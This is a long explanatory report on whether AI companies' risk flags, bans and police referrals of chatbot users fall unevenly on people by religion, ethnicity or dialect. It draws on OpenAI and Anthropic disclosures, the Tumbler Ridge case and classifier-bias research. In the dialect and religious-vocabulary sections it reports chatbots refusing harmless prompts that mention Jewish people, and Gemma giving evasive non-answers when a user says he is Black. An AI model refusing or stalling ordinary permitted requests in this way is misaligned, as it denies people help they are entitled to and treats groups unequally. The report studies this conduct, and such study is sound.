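# When AI companies' risk flags on users track religion, ethnicity or dialect

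## How AI companies flag users and what happens next

Companies that run AI chatbots use software to scan conversations and accounts for signs that a user may hurt someone, be suicidal, or want help with something dangerous. Staff review some of what the software picks out. A flag is a mark that an automated system or a reviewer puts on a user or account as a possible risk. The company may then do nothing, send the user a message with a helpline number, close the account or call the police. Passing a flagged user's details to the police or another outside body is called a referral.

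The flags fall roughly into three kinds. A radicalization flag marks someone who seems to be moving towards political or religious violence. A self-harm flag marks someone who may be suicidal or injuring themselves. A misuse flag marks someone who appears to be using the system to cause harm, for instance to plan an attack or work on a pathogen. These kinds overlap, and a teenager who writes about dying in an attack on a school could receive all three flags.

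None of these flags has to mention who the user is. Religion and ethnicity are protected traits, which means the law forbids discrimination based on them. Dialect is usually protected only through its link to one of them. A system can respond to a protected trait without being designed to detect it, through a proxy, which is a signal that carries information about the trait without naming it, such as a dialect feature or a religious phrase. If a proxy raises the risk score of harmless messages, people who use that phrase or dialect will be flagged more often than their conduct warrants. Where that could happen, and how it could harm them, depends on the steps between a typed message and a visit from the police.

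### Detection and review

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes those steps fairly fully. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, first uses software to check both what users write and how they behave. This software includes classifiers (models that sort text into categories, usually by giving it a score), reasoning models that can work through a case at more length, hash-matching tools that compare a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material, and blocklists.

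When a tool produces a score, the company has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system flags a user. OpenAI's April description gives no threshold values. Suppose a classifier scores messages from 0 to 100 and flags at 80, and a turn of phrase common in one religious community adds ten points. The classifier would flag a harmless message that otherwise scores 72 if it contains that phrase, but not if the writer worded it differently. Lowering the threshold to 70 would catch more people with real plans, but it would also flag the harmless message with either wording.

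OpenAI also looks for patterns that emerge over a long conversation or across several, even when no single message looks alarming. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced one tool for this, the safety summary. A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them when a later conversation raises a serious concern. OpenAI says they are meant to make ChatGPT's answers more careful, but it has not said whether the reviewers who decide on bans also see them.

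In OpenAI's own tests, where the risk became clear only across separate conversations, the notes improved ChatGPT's rate of safe responses by 52% in cases of harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so the absolute gain is unknown. Over more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score matters more here, because a note that mistakes a prayer or a song lyric for a threat could affect how the model treats that person in the next conversation. OpenAI did not report either score by user group.

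After software flags an account or conversation, a person reviews it. OpenAI says this is because automated systems can pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". The reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the flag, set it aside as low risk, find a violation, or escalate the case for closer study. A small team does this first human review for users who seem to be planning to hurt others, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, a Canadian news report from February 2026.

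Human review can remove many mistaken flags without removing the imbalance between groups. If the software flags harmless members of one group twice as often as harmless members of another, and reviewers wrongly uphold one in fifty of these flags in each group, harmless people in the first group still lose their accounts at twice the rate. Even when reviewers dismiss a flag, a stranger has read that person's conversations.

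### What can follow a flag

The mildest response happens inside the chat. When a user seems to be in distress, OpenAI has ChatGPT show local crisis resources, encourage the person to contact a professional or someone they trust and, in the most serious cases, direct them to emergency help. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (April 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic (the maker of the chatbot Claude) and Google have all hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up, for part of this work. The chatbot sends flagged users to ThroughLine, which finds them a nearby human-run service from a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. So far, ThroughLine's work has covered self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders.

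ThroughLine now wants to cover violent extremism as well. Its founder, Elliot Taylor, told Reuters that the new tool would probably combine a chatbot, trained with experts to respond to people who show signs of extremism, with a route to offline mental health services. The firm was in talks about guidance with the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online hate set up in response to the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. Testing had begun, but there was no release date, and Taylor had not decided whether the tool's follow-up would include alerts to the authorities. If it does, someone flagged by mistake while discussing religion or politics could end up with a police file rather than just an unwanted offer of help.

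Taylor also argued against shutting people out. If a chatbot ends the conversation after someone discloses a crisis, he said, nobody knows it happened and the person may still have no support. Reuters cited a 2025 study from New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights that found heavier moderation had sent sympathisers of militant groups to less regulated services such as Telegram.

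Revoking access is a standard response to misuse. When reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access at once, and may ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Lesser steps include warnings and limits on access. Under OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* policy, the company weighs the severity of a violation and the user's record of earlier ones, and it "may" tell the user the reasons. Banned users can appeal. Because past violations count, a wrongful finding that nobody reverses could make the next penalty harsher.

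OpenAI uses a more mechanical system for people who reach its models through other companies' products. *Safety checks*, OpenAI's undated guide for developers, says the company sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by level of risk. A customer organisation whose requests repeatedly score high gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Developers can attach an identifier to each of their users so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. The guide gives suspicious biology or chemistry activity as the current reason for such blocks. It also says that OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier", which would include one blocked in error.

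Some flags lead OpenAI to alert someone other than the user. It may notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's if both its software and trained reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, and it shares only the information needed to support the child. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts have also received an alert when OpenAI deactivates a teenager's account over violence, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). For adults, OpenAI announced in April that it would soon let users name a trusted contact, whom it would notify when the user may need support.

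OpenAI escalates signs of serious real-world harm to a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and contacts the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk" that the user will hurt someone else. In September 2025, OpenAI's position was that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). The April 2026 description also gives only harm to others as a ground for notifying the police.

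### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

One case has shaped how OpenAI applies that last step. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local secondary school, and then herself, according to the German broadcaster DW. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that another 27 people were injured.

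OpenAI banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, and did not contact the police. BetaKit, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that an automated review had flagged her messages, which included references to gun violence. The Standard, also citing the Journal, reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to act.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. Human reviewers had considered whether the account broke the rules and whether it warranted a referral. Based on what they could see at the time, they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the police released the shooter's name, OpenAI discovered that she had also got around the ban with a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed.

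The government of British Columbia disputes this version. In a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in September 2026, it alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended a referral and that the company's leadership refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. OpenAI responded by expressing sympathy and a commitment to work with government and law enforcement. It has refused the province's request for the chat records, so the public cannot tell whether the standard for referral was too strict or whether managers overrode people who had applied it correctly. Only the first would be a reason to loosen the standard.

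OpenAI loosened its criteria for referring accounts. O'Leary wrote that mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and that the criteria allow for a user who never discusses the target, means or timing of an attack. Under the new protocol, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Part of the change came before the shooting. O'Leary dated the work on the criteria to "several months" before the letter, which followed the attack by sixteen days. The company then promised to keep strengthening the criteria with the Canadian government, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and periodically reassess the thresholds its software uses to detect violent activity.

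Even in the weeks after the attack, some people objected to lowering the bar for referring users to the police. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that OpenAI's high bar sounded "quite reasonable" and that a lower, mandatory one could damage privacy. Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that a vast amount of what people type into ChatGPT could suggest some risk, that some of it comes from people with mental health problems, and that the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it. OpenAI said that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families. But Canada's justice minister threatened legislation if the company did not change its approach.

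Neither side of that exchange addressed which users the extra referrals would affect. Any reviewer can look for a named target, a weapon and a date in a transcript. Without them, the reviewer has to infer intent from tone, subject and history, and is more likely to be misled by an unfamiliar dialect or religious idiom than when the user has written down a plan. This is a reason for concern about the looser criteria, but it doesn't prove harm, and OpenAI has released nothing that would settle whether they cause it.

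### Referrals since the change

OpenAI first gave a total for its referrals to law enforcement on 30 October 2026, reporting more than 200 between July and September, a little over two a day. The figure appeared in a post listed on its *Safety* news page as *Community safety report and new protections for teens*. Constantin reported that the company also announced in the post that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may pause the account of a user whose chats end this way several times. A user can face either measure well before OpenAI would consider a referral.

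*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not disclose which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many concerned threats to specific people, how many led to arrests or charges, how the total compared with earlier quarters, or how many users and conversations it came from. OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news stories as support, one of them about a cyberstalking case in Florida.

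The other story concerns a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The account is third-hand, because Rijo took it from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC. The farmer is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to talk through killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, not ChatGPT's replies.

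If the lawyer is right about the records, the police received only the man's half of the conversation. Investigators would have had no way to check whether a violent sentence was an answer to the chatbot's question or a line in a story the two were writing, and either would change how it reads. Outsiders also can't tell whether the referral prevented a murder or led to a man being jailed over words he never meant to act on. A smaller problem is that 54 days before 13 August is 20 June, so the referral probably came before the quarter whose total this case was supposed to support.

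Anthropic also reports users to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), drawing on the local broadcaster WINK News, describes a Florida case that followed the same sequence as OpenAI's. Monitoring software flagged a woman's chats with Claude, an employee read them, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. She had allegedly told Claude she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office, and she faces a felony charge of making a written threat. The sheriff said she had admitted to using Claude like a "diary". A person who thinks of a chatbot as a diary will write in the words they use in private, without considering how a stranger would read them.

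### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes more figures than OpenAI, which gives a single total, but they measure different things. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, and users filed 398,000 appeals against those bans. It also made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation. The ban figure is a poor guide to how many people Anthropic considered dangerous, because it covers every kind of breach, including using Claude from a region where it isn't offered. The page links to a protocol for suicide and self-harm and to reports on government requests for data. It doesn't include the number of users Anthropic has reported to the police on its own initiative, as it did in Florida.

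No AI company appears to have published its flags, bans or referrals broken down by users' religion, ethnicity or dialect. Anthropic's page has no such breakdown, and OpenAI released its total of 200 referrals with no breakdown of any kind. Those referrals could be spread evenly across groups or fall mostly on one.

Even if a breakdown by religion or ethnicity existed, it would need careful handling. OpenAI cautions in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that conversations showing psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in how the company measures them can change the reported numbers significantly. Counts for a single religious or ethnic group would be smaller still, which would make the problem worse.

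OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months. OpenAI says the report will explain how it detects and investigates violence and other safety problems, with anonymized examples and "relevant data". As Rijo observed, the company has not committed to particular metrics, not even referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

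## How religion, ethnicity and dialect get into a flag that never names them

AI companies keep the workings of their flagging models private, so outsiders have learned how a protected trait gets into a score mostly from researchers' tests of other filters, such as hate-speech classifiers, commercial moderation services and the safety filters on image generators. Those filters detect abuse or sexual content, while an AI company may be looking for a planned attack or a suicidal user. But developers build most such classifiers in a similar way. People label example messages as harmful or harmless, and the model learns whatever features distinguish the two groups. This process doesn't separate the features that make a message harmful from those that were just more common in the harmful examples.

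### Group names and religious vocabulary

Suppose a user types: "Can you write an invitation to our mosque's dinner for Muslim and Jewish neighbours?" The request is friendly, but people who abuse Muslims and Jews also use the words "Muslim" and "Jewish". If the training data contains many abusive uses of these words and few friendly ones, the words themselves will raise the risk score.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, traced this effect in a classifier for "toxic" comments, meaning ones rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions of the classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences like "I am a gay man". In the 127,820 comments they used from Wikipedia's discussion pages, "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. "Muslim" appeared in 0.2%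 of the toxic comments and 0.1% of all comments.

To measure the problem, the team built 77,000 test phrases, half of them toxic, by inserting identity words into fixed sentences. They then added to the training data 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected words. On the test phrases, the chance that the model ranked a toxic phrase above a harmless one rose only slightly, from 0.952 to 0.960, and its performance on ordinary comments barely changed. Adding the same number of random passages did not help, which shows that a shortage of harmless examples containing these words was part of the cause.

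Moderation services on sale in 2024 still had the problem. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five of them, including services from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One dataset contained 200 hateful and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

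Hartmann and colleagues also masked words in wrongly flagged texts to see which had raised the score. For OpenAI's service, the five words with the strongest effect included "Muslim", "Chinese" and "Christians" in one dataset and "Jews" in another. When the team swapped only the identity word in otherwise identical sentences, OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall and Amazon's the most, particularly against Muslim and Jewish terms.

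Google's service wrongly flagged many texts about Muslims, yet swapping in Muslim identity words barely changed its scores. Hartmann and colleagues suspect that related words such as "Islam" caused the false flags. If so, a company that tested only the identity words would have missed the proxy.

Chatbots' refusals show a similar pattern. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Its predecessor refused to answer a message whose writer said only that they loved their people and were proud to be Jewish. A refusal is less serious than a flag because it doesn't bring the user to a reviewer's attention. But these models process whole sentences, and a group's name could still outweigh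 the meaning of the sentence.

None of these experiments scored extremism, but the same mechanism could apply if a company trained a radicalization classifier with militant propaganda as the harmful examples and everyday chat as the harmless ones. Propaganda from a group that claims to fight for Islam is full of references to God, martyrs and unbelievers, and everyday chat mostly isn't. A user might write, "My uncle drowned in the flood. Pray that God accepts him as a martyr." Muslims traditionally count a believer who drowns as a martyr, so this is ordinary mourning. The classifier would have little basis for telling this message from propaganda unless its harmless examples included sermons, condolences and religious questions.

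### When the ideology is itself religious

A company can't solve this by ignoring everything religious, because some violent movements define themselves by religion and their supporters describe them that way. An oath of loyalty to a militant group's leader may consist almost entirely of religious language and still be evidence of support for the group.

A made-up example shows why an oath and a prayer should get different weight. A service has a million users, 20 of whom support a violent religious group. A certain devotional phrase appears in the chats of 100,000 users, including all 20 supporters, so using it raises the chance that a user is a supporter from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 5,000. The correlation is real, but a classifier that scores the phrase also moves 99,980 harmless believers closer to the threshold, and the phrase can't help distinguish them from the 20 supporters.

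Now suppose 45 users write out the group's oath. Fifteen are supporters and the other 30 are reporters, students and novelists, so one in three of the people this signal picks out is a supporter. A fair flag depends on how well a piece of content separates dangerous believers from harmless ones, and a classifier trained on propaganda and everyday chat was not trained to make that distinction.

Many messages fall between the prayer and the oath. A theology student, a frightened convert and a would-be attacker might all ask whether scripture permits killing people who leave the faith. The question is relevant to risk only when the would-be attacker asks it, and the wording alone may not show who is asking. A reviewer would need the rest of the conversation and enough knowledge of the religion to recognise that the question is a standard topic of study.

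### Dialect

Someone who writes "He be acting like he run the place. I'm finna tell him about hisself tomorrow" plans to criticise a man to his face. A reader unfamiliar with African American English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak, could mistake the second sentence for a threat to be carried out the next day.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Perspective, Jigsaw's public toxicity scorer. Perspective rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic. It rated the African American English equivalent, "I saw his ass yesterday", 95% toxic, though speakers of the dialect understand it as harmless.

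The team trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets and measured their false positive rates, the share of harmless tweets they wrongly flagged. The first classifier flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9% of those in English typical of white users. For the second, which flagged tweets as abusive, the rates were 26% and 4.5%. Human raters had labelled these tweets harmless, so the classifiers were harsher on the dialect than the people who supplied their training labels.

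Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, checked whether the result depended on a particular dataset. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets, then ran the classifiers on tweets from people who wrote mostly in the style associated with Black users or mostly in the style associated with white users. All five produced gaps. In the widest, a classifier marked 17% of the Black-associated tweets as offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-associated tweets. The gap reversed in one category, where a classifier marked slightly fewer of the Black-associated tweets as racist.

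The team had no independent judgement of whether each tweet was harmful, so some of that gap could reflect real differences in how often people swear or insult each other. They therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained the same potentially offensive word. The gap shrank in most cases but did not disappear.

Large language models may add a subtler prejudice. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) found that models made negative judgements about speakers when only dialect suggested they were Black, but gave more favourable descriptions when the prompt named their race. The contrast was sharpest in newer models trained on human feedback, including GPT-4. OpenAI now uses reasoning models to assess possible violations, so a similar prejudice could affect that assessment as well as the first score.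 However, the experiment did not involve safety flags, and the models have changed since 2024.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, April 2026) compared prompts that state a user's identity with prompts that signal it through dialect. The study had two open models complete 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia. Some prompts introduced the user as a Black, white or Singaporean man. Others left out the introduction and gave the instruction in African American English, Singaporean English or standard English.

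Alibaba's Qwen model never refused. With Google's Gemma, stating that the user was Black raised the chance of a refusal by 7.5 percentage points compared with stating that he was white. Nearly all these refusals were evasive replies, such as requests for the full prompt when it had already been provided. Gemma gave 630 evasive replies when the user said he was Black, 116 when the instruction was in African American English and 95 when it was in standard English with no introduction.

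Dialect therefore made little difference to refusals here, although it had greatly increased wrongful flags in the 2019 experiments. This may be partly because Haq and Saldías put the dialect into a single line of instruction and left the Wikipedia text unchanged. Their result still matters for anyone testing a flag, because adding "I am Black" to a message tests how a system responds to that statement but shows little about how it treats a person who writes in the dialect and never mentions race.

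### Dialect or just unusual spelling

A filter might penalise dialect only because it handles any unfamiliar text badly. The best test of that explanation comes from an August 2026 audit of image generators' filters by Kim, Choi and Kim. *Not Safe for All* used GPT-5.4 to rewrite 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English, which gave 23,080 pairs. About half the prompts asked for something harmful.

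For each dialect prompt, they also made a misspelled version of the standard prompt. They added random typos until the misspelled prompt was as far from the original as the dialect prompt was, measured with a language tool that represents a text's meaning as a position in space. They repeated this five times with different typos. If the filter flagged dialect only because it was unfamiliar, the typos should have raised its false positive rate about as much as the dialect did.

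The figures below are for harmless prompts and an open-source filter called NSFW-T. The maximum similarity is 1, for a prompt identical to the standard version.

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged | Change due to dialect (points) | Change due to matched typos (points) | Similarity to standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.6% | – | – | – |
| Chicano | 43.8% | +28.2 | −0.1 | 0.61 |
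| African American | 32.4% | +16.8 | 0.0 | 0.69 |
| Singaporean | 21.3% | +5.7 | +0.4 | 0.74 |
| Indian | 15.7% | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.75 |
| Jamaican | 8.0% | −7.5 | −0.1 | 0.67 |

One prompt described a boy doing a skateboard trick. The filter, which flagged any prompt that scored 0.5 or higher, gave it 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typos and 0.92 in African American English.

The filter flagged Indian English prompts at almost the same rate as standard English ones. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that the filter tolerates unfamiliar grammar in general but reacts to features of particular marginalised dialects. However, GPT-5.4 changed the Indian English prompts least, so the filter may have had less to react to. Among harmful prompts, similarity to the originals was 0.97 for Indian English and 0.81 for African American English. The gap was smaller for harmless prompts. The amount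 of change can't explain the whole pattern, because the Jamaican prompts were changed more than the African American ones and the filter flagged them less.

The choice of words probably matters too. The rewritten skateboard prompt added the slang "sick jump trick and stuff", and slang like that may appear near swearing in training data. No native speaker wrote or checked the dialect prompts. People who write Indian English use borrowed words and local idioms that an automatic rewrite may leave out, so filters may not treat them like writers of standard English.

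Of the other two filters, LatentGuard, a research tool, caught more harmful prompts in African American English (52%) than in standard English (37%). OpenAI's moderation service caught fewer in African American English (27%) than in standard English (30%), and it flagged only about 0.2% of harmless prompts in any variety of English. The classifiers behind OpenAI's account bans may behave differently.

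Kim and colleagues reproduced the excess flags by training a filter of the NSFW-T type on standard English alone. Its false positive rates for the five dialects differed from the standard English rate by an average of 11.5 percentage points. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the average gap fell to about 0.1 points. The same automatic rewriting produced both the training and test prompts, which probably made the problem look easier to fix than it would be with real users.

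### The people who label the examples

A classifier can also learn a bias from the people who label its training data. If someone texts a friend, "Boy you wild, ima fight you lol," one rater may see a joke and another a threat, so the label depends on which rater gets the message.

Sap and colleagues tested this in a 2019 study using 1,351 tweets and paid raters, about three-quarters of them white. Without any guidance, raters said "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone. The figure was 33% among raters told to consider the dialect and 30% among those told to consider the writer's likely race. The tweets were the same, so the extra labels came from how the raters read them. The team acknowledged that some raters may have said "yes" less often to avoid seeming prejudiced.

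Raters' beliefs also matter. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their views. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were much less likely to call anti-Black posts racist (a correlation of −0.57), and they tended to rate African American English as more toxic. On anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores matched the judgements of people high on the racism scale better than those of people low on it.

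Hiring raters from the affected group would help with some of this, but they won't all agree. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 Black, LGBTQ and women annotators to judge posts containing slurs that some members of their own communities have reclaimed. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance agreement, they scored between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur, so a single "correct" label for such a post would hide their disagreement. They disagreed this much even though they came from networks of AI researchers, a narrow subset of each community.

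*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) warns that even a model trained on perfectly labeled data could learn a false link between dialect and abuse. If a company collects its harmful examples from places where many people write in one dialect, that dialect will be more common among the harmful examples than among the rest, even if every label is correct.

If a company retrains its system on reviewers' decisions, a reviewer who misreads a dialect or a prayer would also affect later users whose chats no reviewer has yet seen.

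### Languages the filter reads badly

Many people type Hindi in Latin letters. A student in Delhi might write "Yaar, is exam ne toh maar daala," which means "Mate, this exam has killed me." A filter that recognises the word for killing but not the joke will raise the risk score. If the filter recognises none of the words, it will let the message through, along with any real threat in the same language.

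*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) tested five open systems in eleven languages. The harmful test messages expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, while the harmless ones resembled hate speech on the surface, for instance because they quoted an insult to condemn it. A system that ranks these messages at random scores 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1.

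The two largest systems averaged 0.81 across nine of the languages, but scored 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, little better than chance. A smaller model from one of the same families scored 0.55 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, so the larger models did little better in those two languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system scored below individual native speakers. Two of the three authors work for a company that sells safety software, and the tests were deliberately hard, so the shortfall may not be the same size on ordinary messages.

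A system that performs poorly in a language doesn't always flag more messages in it. One of the larger systems, PolyGuard, wrongly flagged 69% of the harmless test messages in Arabic and 61% in English. It also missed 16% of the hateful messages in Arabic, compared with under 1% in English, so on this test Arabic speakers got more false alarms and less protection. The other, Qwen3Guard, flagged fewer harmless messages in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but it also missed 77% of the hateful ones, so the low flag rate isn't evidence of fair treatment. If the company had lowered the threshold to catch more hateful messages, the system would have flagged harmless ones at nearly the same rate, because it did little better than guessing in romanised Hindi.

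### Location, payment and network signals

Misuse flags can also draw on information about the account. A chemistry student from Toronto who is visiting her parents in Tehran might connect through a VPN, which hides her location, pay with a prepaid card and ask how pesticides break down in soil. Each detail has an ordinary explanation, but together they resemble the behavior of someone hiding their location while asking about toxic chemicals. People with family in Iran are more likely than other Canadians to produce that combination.

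Davidson and colleagues used a dialect detector built from tweets tagged with a location. Its developers matched each location to census figures on the neighbourhood's racial make-up, then worked out which words were typical of each group, without needing anyone to state their race. Login countries, card issuers and time zones could similarly indicate a user's national origin when combined, though this is an inference that the experiments on tweets did not measure.

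Companies have reasons to look at these signals. Someone evading Anthropic's regional restrictions, for example, may well use a VPN. But someone visiting family can produce the same signals. If past investigations concentrated on accounts linked to a few countries, the training data would contain more confirmed violations from those countries, and the model would give the signals even more weight.

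A company could not prevent all this by deleting religion, race and nationality from its data. Davidson and colleagues trained five classifiers without giving them users' race, and the classifiers still produced the gaps because the words in the tweets carried the same information. Deleting the words for groups would leave related words such as "Mohammed" and "Israeli", which Hartmann and colleagues found also made harmless texts more likely to be flagged. Dialect would be even harder to remove, since it runs through a writer's grammar, spelling and choice of words, and a filter needs those to read the message.

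### From one message to a person's history

A small bias in the signal from each message can become a large one when a system adds up many signals. OpenAI has not said how it combines signals from different conversations.

Suppose harmless messages score 20 out of 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and that writing in a dialect adds 2 points. If the system flags any message that scores above 50, it flags 2.3% of harmless messages in standard English and 3.1% of those in the dialect. Now suppose the system instead flags any user whose last 100 messages average above 23. Averaging cancels most of the random variation but keeps the 2 extra points, so the system flags 2.3% of harmless users who write in standard English and about 25% of those who write in the dialect. The ratio between the two groups' flag rates rises from 1.4 to 11.

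The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that one message's score doesn't predict the next. A person's messages tend to resemble each other, so the increase would usually be smaller than calculated. It would disappear if reviewers recognised the pattern and discounted it.

The experiments on filters can't show how large the effect is in practice, because they score single texts, while AI companies flag people. Sap and colleagues came closest, using tweets from 374 African American and 3,184 white users who had reported their own race. A classifier rated the African American users' tweets offensive 1.5 times as often as the white users' tweets. This shows that the effect reaches people who identify as African American, including those who often write in standard English. But the team still scored each tweet separately and didn't study decisions about closing accounts.

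A person's history can also correct a false alarm. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a message telling a 13-year-old "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult stranger or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter given only the text must score both alike, but a company that can see who is writing and what they said before might tell them apart. However, the more the company can see about a person, the more likely it is to come across a dialect, a prayer or a trip to Tehran.

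## What earlier flagging systems did to minorities

Some organisations have already closed accounts, removed posts, stopped benefits or called the police because of a flag, and they provide evidence of how flags affect people, not just single texts. In five such cases, from social media, counter-terrorism, a benefits office and schools, people inside or outside the organisation checked whether the flags affected a minority more than others.

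### Instagram's account-removal rules

In mid-2019, Facebook researchers tested proposed rules for software that would automatically close Instagram accounts for bullying, hate speech and similar violations. Under these rules, users whose activity suggested they were Black were about 50% more likely to lose their accounts than users who seemed white, according to *Facebook researchers say findings on racial bias were ignored by superiors*, The Hill's summary of a July 2020 NBC News investigation.

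That is a flag-rate ratio of 1.5. The news reports gave no underlying rates, so the rules could have closed three accounts in a thousand instead of two, or thirty instead of twenty. The ratio also includes both deserved and mistaken closures. Because the researchers inferred race from activity, the users they classed as Black may have been those who wrote about certain subjects or in a certain style. If the removal software reacted to the same style, the true ratio for all Black users could be smaller than 1.5.

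Employees blamed a policy, meant to be neutral, under which Facebook judged insults against white people and men by the same standard as insults against Black people and women. Gizmodo's *Facebook Researchers Say Higher-Ups Ignored Their Findings on Instagram's Racist Algorithm* describes an internal chart from July 2019 showing that the software removed proportionally more hate speech against white people than users reported, and proportionally less hate speech against Black, Jewish and transgender people.

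This could explain the 50% gap if Black users wrote more of the remarks that nobody minded. But the chart sorted posts by the group under attack rather than by who wrote them, so it can't confirm this.

The employees told NBC that managers ordered them to stop the research and keep the results from colleagues. Facebook replied that the team's method was flawed but, in the statements reported, didn't say how. Alex Schultz, its vice-president of growth and analytics, denied that the company had ignored research and said it had set extra standards so that staff would study bias rigorously and ethically. According to Gizmodo, Facebook did not deny suspending this kind of research.

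The accounts differ on whether the rules took effect. The Hill reported that Instagram introduced the system despite the finding. Gizmodo and The Daily Beast's *FB Execs Ignored Research Showing Instagram's Algorithm Banned Black Users* reported that Instagram launched a revised version, which its researchers were not allowed to test for racial bias. The second account is more detailed and probably right. If so, the 50% figure describes rules that never took effect, and nobody has a comparable figure for the rules Instagram launched.

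Instagram later set up an Equity team. Brooks, Houston and Wadsworth wrote in *Equity updates* (April 2021) that the team was auditing the technology behind automated enforcement and had introduced a questionnaire that makes staff consider a new model's effects on particular communities before launch. They reported no audit results. That November, Instagram's parent company, by then renamed Meta, said it would look into whether its platforms treated users differently by race, according to MPR News' *Facebook will examine whether it treats Black users differently* (2021).

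Facebook hired civil rights auditors in 2018 for a major study of racial issues on its platform. The auditors later said that the company had not told them the details of its research into algorithms that disproportionately harmed minorities, the Press Herald reported.

### Arabic and Hebrew posts in May 2021

During the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021, many Palestinians complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts. The Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, called for an independent examination. Meta hired the consultancy BSR, which published *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine in May 2021* in September 2022.

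BSR compared languages because Meta doesn't record whether a user is Palestinian or Jewish. It found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content per user and more often left up Hebrew content that broke the rules. The published review gives the direction of these gaps but no percentages. The gap in wrongful removals is still stronger evidence than a gap in total removals would be, because total removals would also rise if more people writing in Arabic had broken the rules.

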